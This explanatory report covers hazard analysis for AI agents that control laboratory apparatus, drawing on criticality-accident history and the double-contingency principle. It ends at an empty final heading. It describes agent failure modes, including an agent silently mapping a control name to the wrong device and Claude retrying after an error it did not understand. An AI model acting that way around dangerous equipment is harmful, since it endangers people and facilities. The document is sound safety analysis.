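# Hazard analysis for AI agents that operate dangerous physical experiments

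## AI agents that operate apparatus, and the basic terms of hazard analysis

Hazard analysis is the study of how a machine or process could harm people or property, and what would prevent that harm. Engineers do it before the machine runs. They developed many of its methods for nuclear facilities, chemical plants and aircraft, where relying on accidents alone to reveal hazards would be too dangerous. People wrote the procedures in those settings, and either people or fixed programs carried them out. Since the early 2020s, a growing number of laboratories have given part of the work of writing and carrying out procedures to AI agents, which are language-model systems that plan steps, issue commands through software tools and act on the results.

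*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) dates the first direct control of laboratory equipment by an AI system to 1990. A later robot, Adam, chose and ran its own experiments on yeast genes. Eve followed, searching for drugs, and became the pattern for the self-driving laboratory, in which software selects, carries out and analyses physical experiments within a set domain. Automated systems for quantum hardware have mostly been narrower, because researchers wrote the whole procedure and the software only searched for the best settings within it (Wang, Qi and colleagues, *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, 2026). A language-model agent can also write the procedure. This is the larger change for hazard analysis, because a reviewer can no longer list in advance every sequence of commands that the apparatus might receive.

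### From a request to a moving magnet

The fullest public account of how a command reaches the apparatus comes from the Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator in Berkeley, California, that supplies X-rays to more than 40 experimental stations called beamlines. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that accelerator staff can instruct in ordinary English. In the paper's example, a user asked the agent about the insertion devices, which are arrays of magnets with an adjustable gap. The agent was to look up the range each gap had covered in the past three days, then move each device from its widest gap to its narrowest and back while measuring the height of the beam.

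The software condensed the request into a short task description, selected the relevant tools and generated a complete plan before it called any tool. The accelerator's control system has more than 230,000 process variables, which are named channels that each read or set one quantity. A specialised agent searched a database of about 10,000 important ones to find the exact channel names for "ID gap". The software then retrieved the past minimum and maximum from the archive. Next, the language model wrote a Python script in three passes, producing an outline, then a format for the results, and then the code. The facility requires an operator's approval for anything that writes to the control system.

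Once it had approval, the script sent target positions to EPICS, the software that the accelerator's operators also use to control the machine, and the actuators moved the magnets. An actuator is any part that turns a command into a physical change, such as a motor, a valve or a heater. Readings returned to the script through EPICS. After each move, the script waited five seconds for the device to settle, read the beam size five times, and went on to the next of 30 positions. The measurement took about an hour. Preparing it took a few minutes, while a person writing the script by hand would typically have needed several hours.

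An error in translating a phrase into a channel name can pass every later check. *Lightfall* (Pandolfi, Guenzing and colleagues, 2026) describes such an error at a beamline at the same facility. The agent there calls a tool, which controls the hardware through a software layer in which every motor and detector accepts the same few commands. In May 2026 a scientist asked the agent to build a control panel for moving samples between two chambers. The agent marked one axis name as doubtful but assigned another, "LL Z", to the wrong device without warning. The scientist noticed the mistake and corrected it. Otherwise, a button labelled for one part of the machine would have driven another, quite possibly with commands that were valid for the part that received them.

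Pandolfi and colleagues state that their agent and its tools lie outside the system that protects people and equipment. Protection comes from the device controllers, which have motion limits and hard stops, and from independent hardware that governs radiation and access to enclosures. Both must reject an unsafe command, whether it comes from an agent or a person.

Speed is another reason to put protection low in the path. *Is Your AI Fast Enough to Run a Fusion Reactor?* (Chen, Byun and colleagues, 2026) studied control at DIII-D, a machine in San Diego that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. Instabilities there develop over microseconds to milliseconds, so small specialised neural networks run inside the control loop. The smallest answered within 3.6 microseconds in 99% of cycles on a single processor core. A language-model agent typically needs seconds to compose a reply, which is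 too slow for such a loop, but it can set targets for a faster program or write one. A person who approves the agent's script approves many commands at once. At the Advanced Light Source, a single script could contain dozens of magnet moves.

### The Model Hardware Standard

Laboratories have mostly built this path themselves, device by device. On 27 August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard, a common specification for the path. The standard began as a collaboration with HHMI Janelia Research Campus, a biomedical research centre in Virginia. *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI* (Forlini, 2026) reports that it works with any language model, including those of Anthropic's competitors.

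Its central part is a standardised driver, the software that translates between a computer and a device. The driver reduces each device to simple read commands, which return a quantity such as a temperature, and write commands, which set one. Code rarely contains everything an operator needs to know, so the driver also has tags in which a user describes the device in plain language, for instance by giving the weight of a robot arm. The driver uses these tags to generate a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust, and which safety limits the driver will enforce. TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude*, a news report on the preview, gives the example of a vendor that limits the speeds and angles at which an AI may move a heavy arm.

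An agent can then communicate with the device through the Model Context Protocol (a widely used way of connecting language models to software tools), a command line, or code files. The agent uses code files for long tasks and for anything that must run faster than its own step-by-step reasoning. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude repeatedly nudged a laser and used a camera to see where the beam went, until it could write a fixed script that aligned the laser with a single command.

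The declared limits matter most for safety. According to QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026), an account by a quantum-computing company that took part in the preview, the standard enforces each device's bounds, interlocks and emergency stops at the hardware interface, independently of the model. (An interlock physically or electrically prevents an action unless set conditions hold.) If that works as described, an agent that misjudges a situation still cannot push a device past its declared bounds. This enforcement doesn't help if the declared bounds are wrong. Anthropic lets users fill in the tags through an agent that interviews them about their equipment, and one false entry could then both mislead the operating agent and set the wrong limit.

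Outsiders had little means of testing the limits when the preview opened. *Model Hardware Standard*, a summary by the software firm noze, notes that as of 29 August 2026 Anthropic had not released the specification, a written security model or a suite of conformance tests. The best evidence in the summary comes from Carnegie Mellon University, where researchers deliberately created six faults, including a missing sample plate, a disconnected camera and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before any device moved. This is the right kind of test, but six trials on bench equipment are little evidence of how the system would handle rarer faults or more dangerous machines.

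From 20 January 2027, the European Union's new machinery regulation will cover safety functions that rely on AI. TNW argues that a file that limits a robot arm's speed performs a safety function, and that in high-risk categories a manufacturer's own declaration of conformity would no longer be enough.

### What agents operate in 2026

Most of the equipment is bench-scale. Researchers at the drug company Genentech had Claude coordinate a liquid handler, a robot arm and a plate reader to measure protein concentrations. Janelia is using the standard on a microscope that had needed programs from seven vendors. QuEra put an agent in control of about $0.7 million of laser hardware. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2026) built an agent that turns a scientist's goals into instructions for a robot that studies battery materials, and *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026)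 describes agents working with air-sensitive solid materials. Wang and colleagues let an agent write and run control code for a trapped-ion experiment, though the agent never communicates with the hardware directly and has no access to the most hazardous devices.

Some of this equipment can injure people. A laser can blind someone, and a robot arm can break bones. Among these published cases, though, the stakes are probably highest at the accelerator, where they are largely financial and scientific. Hellert and colleagues warn that one incorrect magnet setting can lose the beam or damage hardware, and that any interruption of the beam means at least half an hour of lost time across dozens of experiments.

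A limited search of public sources found no language-model agent that operates fissile, explosive or comparably dangerous apparatus. This is weak evidence that none exists, because laboratories that handle explosives or weapons material publish little about how they control these materials.

The nearest case involved a different kind of AI. In July 2026, Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) announced that software running in Idaho had adjusted the power of PUR-1, a low-power research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. The team began with a conventional digital control loop, then added a reinforcement-learning model, which learns by trial and reward, running inside a simulation of the reactor. The system calculated movements for an auxiliary control rod and sent them through a cloud connection, and nobody on site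 moved a rod by hand. The reactor's own safety systems kept full control throughout. The system did not use a language model, but a rod drive responds the same way to a command from any kind of software.

In published work on reactors and fusion, language models simulate, propose or advise. Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, trained a small language model for reactor control on synthetic scenarios. *NuHF Claw* (2026) proposes an agent that advises the operators of a nuclear control room, on the grounds that developers build most agents to complete tasks rather than to contain risk. The agents in *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy* (2025) run fusion simulations and operate no apparatus, but their developers present the system as a first step towards AI control of future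 fusion power plants. *GURU* (2026) describes a related design for compact reactors, in which the learned layer can only propose and rank actions. The system then tests the chosen action in about 100 variations of a physics simulation before any command reaches an actuator.

### Hazards, initiating events and safety controls

A *hazard* is a condition of the apparatus or its materials that can lead to harm. Habermaier, in a University of Augsburg thesis on safety-critical systems, similarly uses the word for situations or conditions that may cause accidents. An *initiating event* starts the sequence that leads from the hazard to the harm. A *safety control* is any device, limit or procedure that people rely on to prevent an accident or reduce its harm.

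When a heavy robot arm shares a room with technicians, the hazard is a moving mass within reach of a human body. The initiating event could be a wrong angle in an agent's command, a slipping brake, or a technician stepping over the marked line. The safety controls include the speed limit in the driver, the fence, and the emergency-stop button.

Under these definitions, an agent's mistake is usually an initiating event, and the hazard already exists. A laboratory can therefore lower the risk without improving the agent, by putting the hazard out of its reach. An agent can also create a hazard, for example by directing a robot to combine two chemicals that are harmless apart. At the University of Washington, an agent watches a DNA-copying reaction and halts it at the right moment, which is a sensible use of an agent when only the sample is at stake. But if a laboratory relied on the same agent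 to operate dangerous equipment and to monitor its safety, one misreading could start a dangerous sequence of events and leave it undetected.

The importance of a hazard depends on how serious the resulting loss could be. The least serious loss is a spoiled experiment. When bubbles in a protein solution caused errors at Genentech, Claude first tried again in the same well with different settings, which stirred the liquid and made more bubbles, according to noze. A person had to explain what was happening. The errors wasted some protein solution and some time. Damaged equipment is a more serious loss, and a replacement may take months to arrive, but the laboratory can usually pay for one or for repairs. The deaths of people or the destruction of a facility belong in a separate class, because no later action restores what was lost. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024), a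 perspective on automated chemistry, treats the whole range, from near-misses to catastrophic failures, as relevant to its field.

A *catastrophic failure mode* is a way of failing that kills people or destroys a facility, and that nobody can undo once it has begun. A slow leak of toxic gas may also kill people, but it does not meet this definition if an alarm sounds early enough for people to leave the building and close the valve.

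Agents learn to use equipment largely by trial and error, which depends on being able to undo a bad trial. QuEra's agent evaluated roughly 12,500 laser settings, and the system detected and reversed every one that broke the laser's lock on its target frequency. When equipment can fail catastrophically, a single bad trial can cause an accident. Retrying after a failure it had not understood, as Claude did with the bubbles, would be a dangerous habit for an agent operating such equipment.

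### Criticality as a comparison

When a neutron strikes an atom of certain heavy elements, chiefly uranium or plutonium, the atom can split, releasing energy and usually two or three more neutrons. Many of those neutrons escape, or other atoms absorb them without splitting. If on average one neutron from each split splits another atom, the reaction sustains itself, a condition called *criticality*. If the average is higher than one, the power grows, sometimes enormously within a fraction of a second. Reactors sustain such a reaction on purpose, behind shielding. A *criticality accident* is an unintended self-sustaining chain reaction, and it releases a burst of radiation that can kill people nearby. The rapid rise and fall in power is called an *excursion*.

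These accidents are a useful comparison for agents because they show a catastrophic failure mode clearly. The fastest excursions peak before a person could react, and a radiation dose is irreversible, so any safeguard had to be in place beforehand. Investigators have documented about sixty of these accidents since 1945 in unusual detail, often including the individual decisions that preceded them and the controls that failed. The nuclear industry based its design rules partly on this experience, which makes it possible to check a rule against the accidents it should have prevented.

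The comparison is weaker in other respects. Criticality is one physical process, and specialists can calculate in advance how close an operation will come to it. A chemistry robot faces many unrelated hazards, some of which have no such calculation. The record also describes errors by people who were tired, hurried or badly informed, and who often stood beside the material. An agent does not tire, and its operators may be in another building. However, it can issue a long run of commands before anyone looks, and copies of the same model may repeat the same misunderstanding in many laboratories. Finally, the record omits the far larger number of operations that went safely, so it can show how controls fail but gives no failure rate that a laboratory could apply to an agent.

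## The record of criticality accidents

Most of what outsiders know about criticality accidents as a group comes from *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000), which describes 60 accidents between 1945 and 1999. It leaves out accidents at large power reactors. Three American and three Russian specialists wrote the report, expanding a review that William Stratton of Los Alamos first issued in 1967. Specialists often cite it by its Los Alamos number, LA-13638.

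The 60 accidents fall into two groups. Some happened in process plants, which purify, convert or recover uranium and plutonium, and where a chain reaction should never start. The others happened in research reactors and critical experiments, where physicists deliberately bring material to criticality or close to it.

| | Process plants | Reactors and critical experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 22 | 38 |
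| Deaths | 9 | 12 |
| Damage to equipment | None | Severe in 9 accidents |
| Criticality is | A failure in itself | Expected |
| Usual protection for staff | Limits and procedures | Shielding or distance |

McLaughlin and colleagues separate accidents in experiments from those in process plants because criticality is expected in an experiment. An experiment goes wrong when the reaction grows too fast or starts while someone is standing nearby. Experimenters are also usually experts in the physics, whereas plant operators seldom are and may work within arm's length of the material. McLaughlin and colleagues therefore warn that lessons from experiments do not carry over directly to process plants.

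A laboratory agent that moves liquids through a fixed routine is like a plant operator, while QuEra's agent, which searched for laser settings by trial and error, was closer to an experimenter.

Deaths per accident were only slightly lower among experimenters, about 0.3 against 0.4, although the shielding would be expected to make them far lower. All twelve deaths came from eight of the 38 accidents, and people were handling the material directly in at least two of those eight.

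### How often the accidents happened

The first reported process accident happened in 1953 at the Mayak plant in Russia, after a decade or so of work with large amounts of uranium and plutonium. Production then grew quickly in Russia and the United States, and around 1960 the rate reached about one accident a year in each country. After the mid-1960s it fell to roughly one every ten years. The review lists fifteen process accidents from 1957 to 1965, and only six worldwide from 1966 to 1999.

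A drop of that size is very unlikely to be chance, even with so few accidents. McLaughlin and colleagues attribute it to vessels designed to prevent a chain reaction, specialists assigned to criticality safety, better data, written standards and more attention from senior managers. These changes arrived within a few years of one another, so the record cannot show how much each contributed. The drop is also measured in accidents per year rather than per operation, because the review does not give the number of operations the plants carried out.

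The count of process accidents was badly incomplete for decades. The 1989 edition of the review described eight, seven American and one British. Twenty had happened by then, and the missing twelve were all Soviet. American and Russian specialists reconstructed them in the 1990s from original notes and long conversations with people who had first-hand knowledge. The review also dropped one supposed Soviet accident from its list of experiments, because the original reference was judged to concern some other source of radiation.

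The most recent accident in the review happened at Tokaimura, Japan, in September 1999. No later accident had been reported anywhere by October 2020, according to the NCSD Education Committee's *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020), a white paper from the American Nuclear Society's criticality safety division. The last American accident was in 1978. If accidents had continued at the 1966–1999 rate, independently of one another, the chance of a 21-year gap would have been about 1 in 40. Safety has therefore probably kept improving, unless plants now do less of this work or report fewer of their accidents.

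It is disputed whether an explosion in northern Russia on 8 August 2019 was a criticality accident. It killed seven people who were recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile from the White Sea. That October, Thomas DiNanno, a US State Department official, attributed the explosion to "a nuclear reaction" (Bugos 2019, *U.S. Reveals Assessment of Russian Explosion*). The Washington Times (2019) quoted him calling it a criticality accident. Russia's nuclear corporation had spoken of work on an "isotope power source" (The War Zone 2019, *Evidence Grows That Russia's Nuclear-Powered Doomsday Missile Was What Blew Up*), which normally makes heat by radioactive decay, without a chain reaction. The white paper, published a year after the explosion, still gave 1999 as the date of the last reported accident.

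Companies have also kept quiet about accidents. In June 1999, three months before Tokaimura, control rods slipped out of position during an inspection at the Shika 1 power reactor in Japan and started a chain reaction that lasted 15 minutes. This became public only in 2007 (World Nuclear News, *Shika 1 criticality rated at INES 2*, 2007). A representative of the utility called its conduct a "cover up" (World Nuclear News, *Reactions to Shika 1 criticality*). Also in 2007, the Tokyo Electric Power Company disclosed a probable criticality at its Fukushima plant in 1978, which may have lasted seven and a half hours (World Nuclear News, *Tepco reveals series of past incidents*, 2007). Power reactors fall outside the review's scope, so neither event changes its totals. But they show that a regulated company in an open country could hide a chain reaction for years when nobody was hurt. A fatal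 accident is much harder to hide, so the count of deaths is probably more reliable than the count of accidents.

### What caused the process accidents

McLaughlin and colleagues found that each of the 22 process accidents had several causes, none of them sufficient alone. Equipment failure was at most a minor factor. They attributed none of the accidents to a faulty calculation by a criticality analyst, the specialist who works out what a plant can safely handle. They judged that human action was the dominant cause of every accident, and that supervisors, senior managers and regulators shared responsibility for each one.

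An accident at the Electrostal plant near Moscow in November 1965 shows how such causes combine. The plant had just switched to a more hazardous grade of uranium. Two filters were meant to keep uranium powder out of a vacuum system, but investigators found one missing and the other loose. Each shift was also required to have the system's water analysed, which could have revealed the build-up, but none had done so since production restarted 12 days earlier. Managers had planned to add a third filter because of the new material but restarted production before it was installed. Nobody received a significant radiation dose.

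Equipment could also give misleading readings while working as designed. At the Siberian Chemical Combine in December 1963, level indicators in a set of vessels detected one kind of liquid but not another, which the designers had not expected to collect there. The second liquid built up undetected in one vessel until a chain reaction began. Staff later set off another excursion when they tried to drain the vessel.

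The finding about calculations is weaker than it sounds because many of the accidents happened before managers assigned criticality specialists to help plant operators, when there were fewer calculations to get wrong. A calculation did go wrong in one of the experiments, at Los Alamos in 1952. Two people independently made the same arithmetic error, and the team did not plot a graph that would have exposed it, although its own rules required the graph. The team was working by remote control, and nobody received any radiation.

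Citing "human action" as a cause also requires care. People designed, staffed and supervised every plant, so an investigator who goes back far enough will always find a human decision. McLaughlin and colleagues call the way they drew lessons "necessarily subjective" because the records often included what an operator did but seldom what the operator was thinking.

The specific human causes are more useful than the general finding. Two accidents resulted from staff misreporting laboratory results by telephone. In one fatal accident, a shift dealing with a process upset did not write down the recovery procedure, and some of the next shift never learned of it. At least one other person died after a supervisor improvised to bring a process back within its limits before management noticed. Most of the accidents happened at the height of the Cold War, when production quotas took priority.

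Many of the accidents also happened during non-routine work, but the authors consider 22 cases too few to support a strong conclusion about that. A speaker at a 1973 safety course went further, saying that the few known accidents "do not permit any statistical analysis". Schlesser reprinted the talk in *Nuclear Criticality Safety*, a set of course notes from Los Alamos. The speaker was right about any ranking of causes, but the accident rate fell by enough that the decline is clear even with so few cases.

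### Los Alamos, 1945 and 1946

The first two deaths in the review occurred at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory in New Mexico. Both accidents involved the same piece of plutonium, and both victims were experts working by hand.

On 21 August 1945 the physicist Harry Daghlian was experimenting alone, except for an Army guard in the building who took no part. Daghlian was about to add a heavy component when the neutron counters beside him showed that it would take the assembly past criticality. As he drew back his hand, the component slipped and fell into place. He pushed it off at once, but he had received a dose of about 510 rem and died within a month. (The rem measures radiation weighted by its effect on the body, and a sudden dose of around 400 kills roughly half of those who receive it without treatment.) The guard received about 50 rem. The accident happened even though the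 instruments worked and Daghlian read them correctly and reacted to them.

The laboratory went on working by hand. Nine months later, on 21 May 1946, Louis Slotin was demonstrating the technique to several colleagues. He had planned to return to teaching but had stayed to train his replacements, according to the National Park Service's *Slotin Building*. Only a screwdriver in his hand kept two parts of the assembly a safe distance apart, and it slipped. He probably separated them in under half a second, but he received about 2,100 rem and died nine days later. The seven other people in the room received between 37 and 360 rem.

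The New Yorker's *The Demon Core and the Strange Death of Louis Slotin* (2016) recounts that the physicist Enrico Fermi had warned Slotin he would be "dead within a year" if he carried on. Hugh Paxton, a veteran of the Los Alamos experiments, blamed wartime urgency for the practice of working by hand, in a historical paper that Schlesser also reprints. Urgency explains how the practice began, but not why it continued after Japan announced its surrender, about a week before the first accident and nine months before the second.

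After Slotin's accident, his colleague Raemer Schreiber sent the laboratory's deputy director, Darol Froman, a memo on how to avoid another. The New Yorker quotes a memo from this time that recommends remote controls and "more liberal use of the inverse-square law". Radiation from a small source weakens with the square of the distance, so a person ten times as far away receives about a hundredth of the dose. Froman banned further experiments until staff could run them remotely. The laboratory built a new facility with its control room a quarter of a mile away, and the first remote experiment took place on 13 April 1947, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *Lest We Forget*.

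Los Alamos had eight more accidental excursions in experiments and reactors between 1949 and 1962, none of them fatal. In the first, an operator was still moving control rods by hand and received a small dose. In the foreword to the review, Paxton recalled a person at the controls exclaiming "a disaster!" during a remote experiment, and wrote that a distance of a quarter of a mile made each such disaster harmless to the staff. But an excursion in 1957 damaged Lady Godiva, a small experimental reactor, beyond practical repair.

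Working at a distance thus did little to prevent mistakes but greatly reduced the deaths they caused. It protected only the people who did it, however, and later experiments elsewhere killed two people at Chelyabinsk-70 in 1968 and one at Sarov in 1997.

### Wood River Junction, 1964

The United Nuclear Corporation's plant at Wood River Junction, Rhode Island, which recovered uranium from the waste of fuel factories, began operating in March 1964. None of its nine operators had worked with nuclear material before. An accident occurred there in July, and the Atomic Energy Commission, then the American regulator, appointed a committee to review it. Bills, Doan and colleagues (1964) concluded in *Report of the AEC Technical Review Committee* that no factor was solely responsible.

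The trouble started when a cleaning solvent picked up uranium so quickly that a batch lasted about a week, instead of the six months or more that the designers had expected. There was no written procedure for removing the uranium, so the operators devised their own method. They mixed the solvent with a washing solution in a bottle designed to be safe for uranium, and rocked the heavy bottle by hand, usually across their shoulders.

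In mid-July an operator suggested instead using a tank on the third floor with a motorised stirrer, which the plant used to prepare washing solution. It was not designed for uranium and lacked the built-in protection of the bottles. A supervisor agreed, as long as the solvent contained very little uranium. The operator passed the idea to Robert Peabody on the next shift, and Peabody's supervisor also agreed. It seems nobody told the plant superintendent.

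The company had stated in its licence application that no uranium would go into that tank, according to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Compliance Investigation Report* (1964). In its covering letter, the regulator had pointed out the ban on unapproved changes. Safer equipment for washing the solvent had already reached the plant but had not been installed. Over about a week, the two operators washed ten to twelve bottles each in the tank without an accident.

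On 23 July an evaporator became blocked. Workers cleared it and bottled the highly concentrated uranium solution that came out, using the same type of bottle that held dirty solvent. For months, solvent on the outside of the plant's bottles had loosened first the gummed labels and then the sticky tape. By July rubber bands held the tags on, and a knock could dislodge them. Operators also reused tags up to six or seven times, crossing out the last entry each time.

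Early in the evening of 24 July, Peabody carried one of the bottles of concentrated solution up to the tank and began pouring it in. The bottle was almost empty when the chain reaction started. There was a flash of light, and about a fifth of the liquid shot out of the tank, some of it as high as the ceiling. Peabody fell, got up and ran from the building, but he died 49 hours later.

It is still unclear why Peabody chose that bottle. He said afterwards that he had needed an empty bottle and had picked one he believed held solvent. But the bottle had been correctly labelled, and it stood behind ropes he would have had to move. McLaughlin and colleagues report that the label was later found on the floor near the cart. Peabody had told his supervisor shortly before that some bottles were mislabelled. Bills and colleagues could not reconcile these facts. *Wood River Junction Was the First*,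 from the New England Historical Society, says this was Peabody's second job, which he worked to support a wife and nine children. He may therefore have been tired, though the committee did not list fatigue among the causes.

About an hour and a half later, the superintendent and the shift supervisor went back in to drain the tank and prevent another reaction. The superintendent switched off the stirrer, and as the swirling liquid settled, it very probably went critical a second time. Neither man noticed, and the alarm couldn't warn them because it was still sounding from the first excursion. Investigators later inferred the second excursion from the men's radiation doses, which were too high for what they had reported doing. The doses were roughly 60 and 100 rad (a unit of absorbed radiation, not weighted for biological effect). Bills and colleagues considered the evidence good but not definitive,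 and criticised the men for going in without an informed assessment of the situation.

The manager responsible for nuclear safety or a regulator might have caught the improvised procedure. But the manager worked in Missouri and had apparently not visited since the plant started up 131 days earlier, and no regulator had visited either.

In hindsight, all this looks more like a chain of warnings than it can have seemed at the time. Loose labels, spoken handovers and a convenient short cut must have been common at plants that never had an accident, and nobody investigated those plants. The committee was unsure whether the labelling had contributed directly. Even some basic facts remain uncertain, partly because people had moved things during the re-entries. Estimates of Peabody's dose range from about 8,000 rem in the committee's report to around 15,000 rad in the regulator's preliminary report,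 but all are far above a fatal dose. The doubt about why he took the bottle matters more for choosing a remedy, since better labels would have helped if he misread the label but not if he didn't look at it.

### Putting an agent in the operator's place

None of the 60 accidents involved an AI agent, so any lesson about agents is an inference from the mistakes of people.

An agent would remove some of the causes, such as a slipped hand or an operator working a second job. It can send laboratory results as data instead of by telephone. If the software keeps a complete log, the next shift can find out what the last one did, which was often impossible at Wood River Junction. Agents also make it easier to keep people at a distance, which ended the deaths in experiments at Los Alamos. That benefit disappears whenever somebody enters the room to refill or repair equipment or to rescue someone. The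 two men who received the later doses at Wood River Junction had gone in to make the tank safe.

Wrong records would remain a hazard. An agent identifies a bottle by its database entry or a code on its side, and somebody has to keep that record accurate. The agent at the Advanced Light Source that matched an axis name to the wrong device made much the same error as a worker who takes the wrong bottle. A scanner that rejected any unapproved bottle would probably have stopped Peabody and would also stop an agent, so the protection would come from the scanner, whoever handled the bottle.

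An agent would probably still improvise as well. The stirred tank was available and faster than shaking bottles by hand, and two supervisors had approved it. An agent told to clean solvent could easily propose the same thing. Its one advantage is that it could search the licence papers in seconds and find the sentence that excluded uranium from the tank. This works only if someone has given it the papers and the relevant rule exists in writing. An agent that learns from trial and error would also see the twenty or more bottles that the operators washed without incident as good evidence that the method was safe, although those trials had all used weak solution and gave no evidence about strong solution.

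The supervisor who improvised to get a process back within its limits was afraid of being found out. An agent may act with similar haste without that fear, simply by trying again, as Claude did with the bubbles at Genentech.

Agents would also add causes that the record does not contain: long runs of unchecked commands, errors shared by copies of one model, and complete dependence on instruments. The level indicators at the Siberian plant did not show that the vessel was filling, so an agent there would have had no way to know. The human operators missed it too, but a person walking past can notice a leak or a strange noise that no sensor covers.

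Nobody knows how often people do notice such things. Accident reports record when operators failed, but usually leave out the times an operator saw something odd and stopped. A laboratory that replaces its operators with an agent may therefore lose a safety control whose strength nobody has measured. McLaughlin and colleagues recommend that plants give their operators the authority to stop work. A laboratory could give an agent the same authority, but someone would first have to establish which actions are safe to stop. At Wood River Junction, for example, switching off a stirrer probably restarted the reaction.

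## The double-contingency principle

At Wood River Junction, once supervisors had allowed uranium into the stirred tank, a single wrong bottle was enough to kill a man. Criticality specialists have a rule against processes that are one mistake away from an accident, called the *double-contingency principle*. Under ANSI/ANS-8.1, the main American standard for handling fissionable material outside reactors, designers should build in enough safety that a criticality accident would take "at least two unlikely, independent, and concurrent changes in process conditions". Each change is a *contingency*. *ANS Issues a Response to an Inquiry on ANS-8.10-2015* (2026), a set of official answers from the American Nuclear Society to a user's questions, still uses this wording.

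*Nuclear Criticality Safety Performance Requirements and Double Contingency Principle* (2005) gives the most detailed official interpretation of each word of the principle. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial nuclear plants in the United States, wrote this guidance for the staff who review fuel plants.

### What each word requires

A *change in process conditions* is a physical departure from the state that the safety analysis assumed, such as a flooded room or an overloaded container. *Criticality Safety* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), distinguishes the change from the events that can cause it. An operator's error, a burst pipe, firefighting or extreme weather could each flood a room, but the flood is still one contingency. The two changes may involve the same physical quantity, but the NRC prefers two different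 ones because it is hard to control a single quantity in two completely independent ways.

The NRC considers a change *unlikely* if staff should expect it rarely or never during the life of the facility. ONR does not count a change as unlikely if it could foreseeably happen more than once in a plant's lifetime, which it takes as 50 years. ONR also warns that a frequent operation may need several safety measures before a change counts as unlikely, because a task that staff repeat every day gives an error many chances to occur. The NRC wants this judgement to rest on objective features of the controls, such as their margin and the conditions they work in. If a supposedly unlikely change happens, that generally reveals a flaw in the design.

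Two changes are *independent* if they have separate causes and neither causes the other or makes it more likely. Related actions by the same person, or with the same equipment, are generally not independent.

Two changes are *concurrent* if the first is still in effect when the second occurs, even if they started at different times. At Wood River Junction, operators had been washing solvent in the stirred tank for about a week before the wrong bottle reached it. American rules for storing spent reactor fuel avoid the ambiguity with the phrase "concurrent or sequential" (NRC's *§ 72.124 Criteria for nuclear criticality safety*).

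How quickly staff notice the first change therefore matters a great deal. Suppose that each of two independent changes happens on average once in 50 years. If each goes uncorrected for a year, the two will overlap about once in 1,250 years. If staff correct each within a day, they will overlap about once in 450,000 years. The second figure is not realistic for an actual plant, because a common cause would almost certainly produce both changes sooner. But the comparison shows why the NRC wants staff to find and correct a failure in much less time than the expected interval between failures.

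### Two changes, not two devices

According to the NRC, a process may need fewer or more than two controls to meet the double-contingency principle. One control is enough if it has no credible way to fail, as with a very sturdy vessel whose design prevents a chain reaction and whose surroundings cannot corrode it. A process needs more than two if two would guard only some of the routes to an accident. Most processes have many such routes, and an accident by any of them must require at least two changes.

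A *safety margin* is the distance between a condition and the point at which an accident begins. The NRC expects a process to stay safe, with some margin left, after either contingency has happened alone. It rejects a working limit so close to the accident point that a small slip would cause an accident. But even a wide margin does not ensure that an accident requires two changes, since one large mistake can exceed it.

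*Defence in depth* is broader than double contingency. American rules define it as successive levels of protection, so that safety never depends wholly on one element of a plant's design, construction, maintenance or operation. Those levels can include alarms, shielding and evacuation plans, which limit harm after an accident has begun. Double contingency concerns only what has to go wrong before an accident can happen, so a plant could satisfy it without having an alarm.

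### Recommendation, criterion and requirement

ANSI/ANS-8.1 recommends the double-contingency principle as one of seven technical practices that help a plant meet a requirement. Before an operation begins or changes, the plant must establish that the whole process will stay below criticality under normal and credible abnormal conditions. In the slides *Nuclear Criticality Safety Performance Requirements*, NRC engineer Tripp summarizes the difference in legal force as "should vs. shall".

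Federal law is stricter about new commercial fuel plants. Section 70.64 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations lists criteria that their designs must meet, including "adherence to the double contingency principle" (the text is on FindLaw). The NRC allows exceptions, but expects them to be extremely rare and wants convincing proof that strict adherence is impracticable. Many operators of older plants accepted the principle as a condition of their licences. In the 1990s the Department of Energy, which owns the American weapons laboratories, required it in its own orders on facility safety. The commercial rules may soon change, because the NRC's *Modernizing Materials Licensing* proposes amending the part of the code that contains the criterion.

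A separate section, 70.61, requires a plant to make any credible event with high consequences "highly unlikely" or else limit its consequences. A criticality accident would usually fall into this class, since a worker nearby could receive more than 100 rem. The section also requires every process to stay below criticality in normal and credible abnormal conditions, chiefly through prevention. While the NRC was drafting the section, companies asked it not to treat criticality accidents as high-consequence events and not to attach numerical likelihoods to double contingency. The compromise left it unclear whether both of the section's requirements applied to criticality.

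The NRC resolved the matter in its 2005 guidance by comparing the two requirements. A plant that prevents criticality accidents also prevents the deaths they would cause, so it meets the "highly unlikely" requirement. But a plant could meet that requirement by protecting its workers with thick walls and still have a criticality accident.

Double contingency satisfies both demands only if three conditions hold. The plant must formally designate the controls as items it relies on for safety. The process must remain below criticality, with an acceptable margin, after either change. With proper testing and maintenance, the controls must be reliable enough to make each change unlikely. An analyst's judgment that two events are each unlikely is therefore not enough to show that their combination is highly unlikely. Tripp notes that some arrangements the NRC accepted in the past may fall short of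 this standard.

In May 2026, the American Nuclear Society confirmed an exception for shielded operations in response to a user's question. A single credible abnormal condition may acceptably lead to an accident if shielding and confinement keep the dose to anyone outside to 10 rem or less. Plants should keep such operations to a minimum. Where prevention depends mainly on procedures, a single inadvertent departure from them must not be able to cause an accident. The exception no longer applies when someone enters the shielded area. The standard does not define "credible", leaving it to the judgement of criticality specialists, operations supervisors and other professionals.

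### Miscounted contingencies

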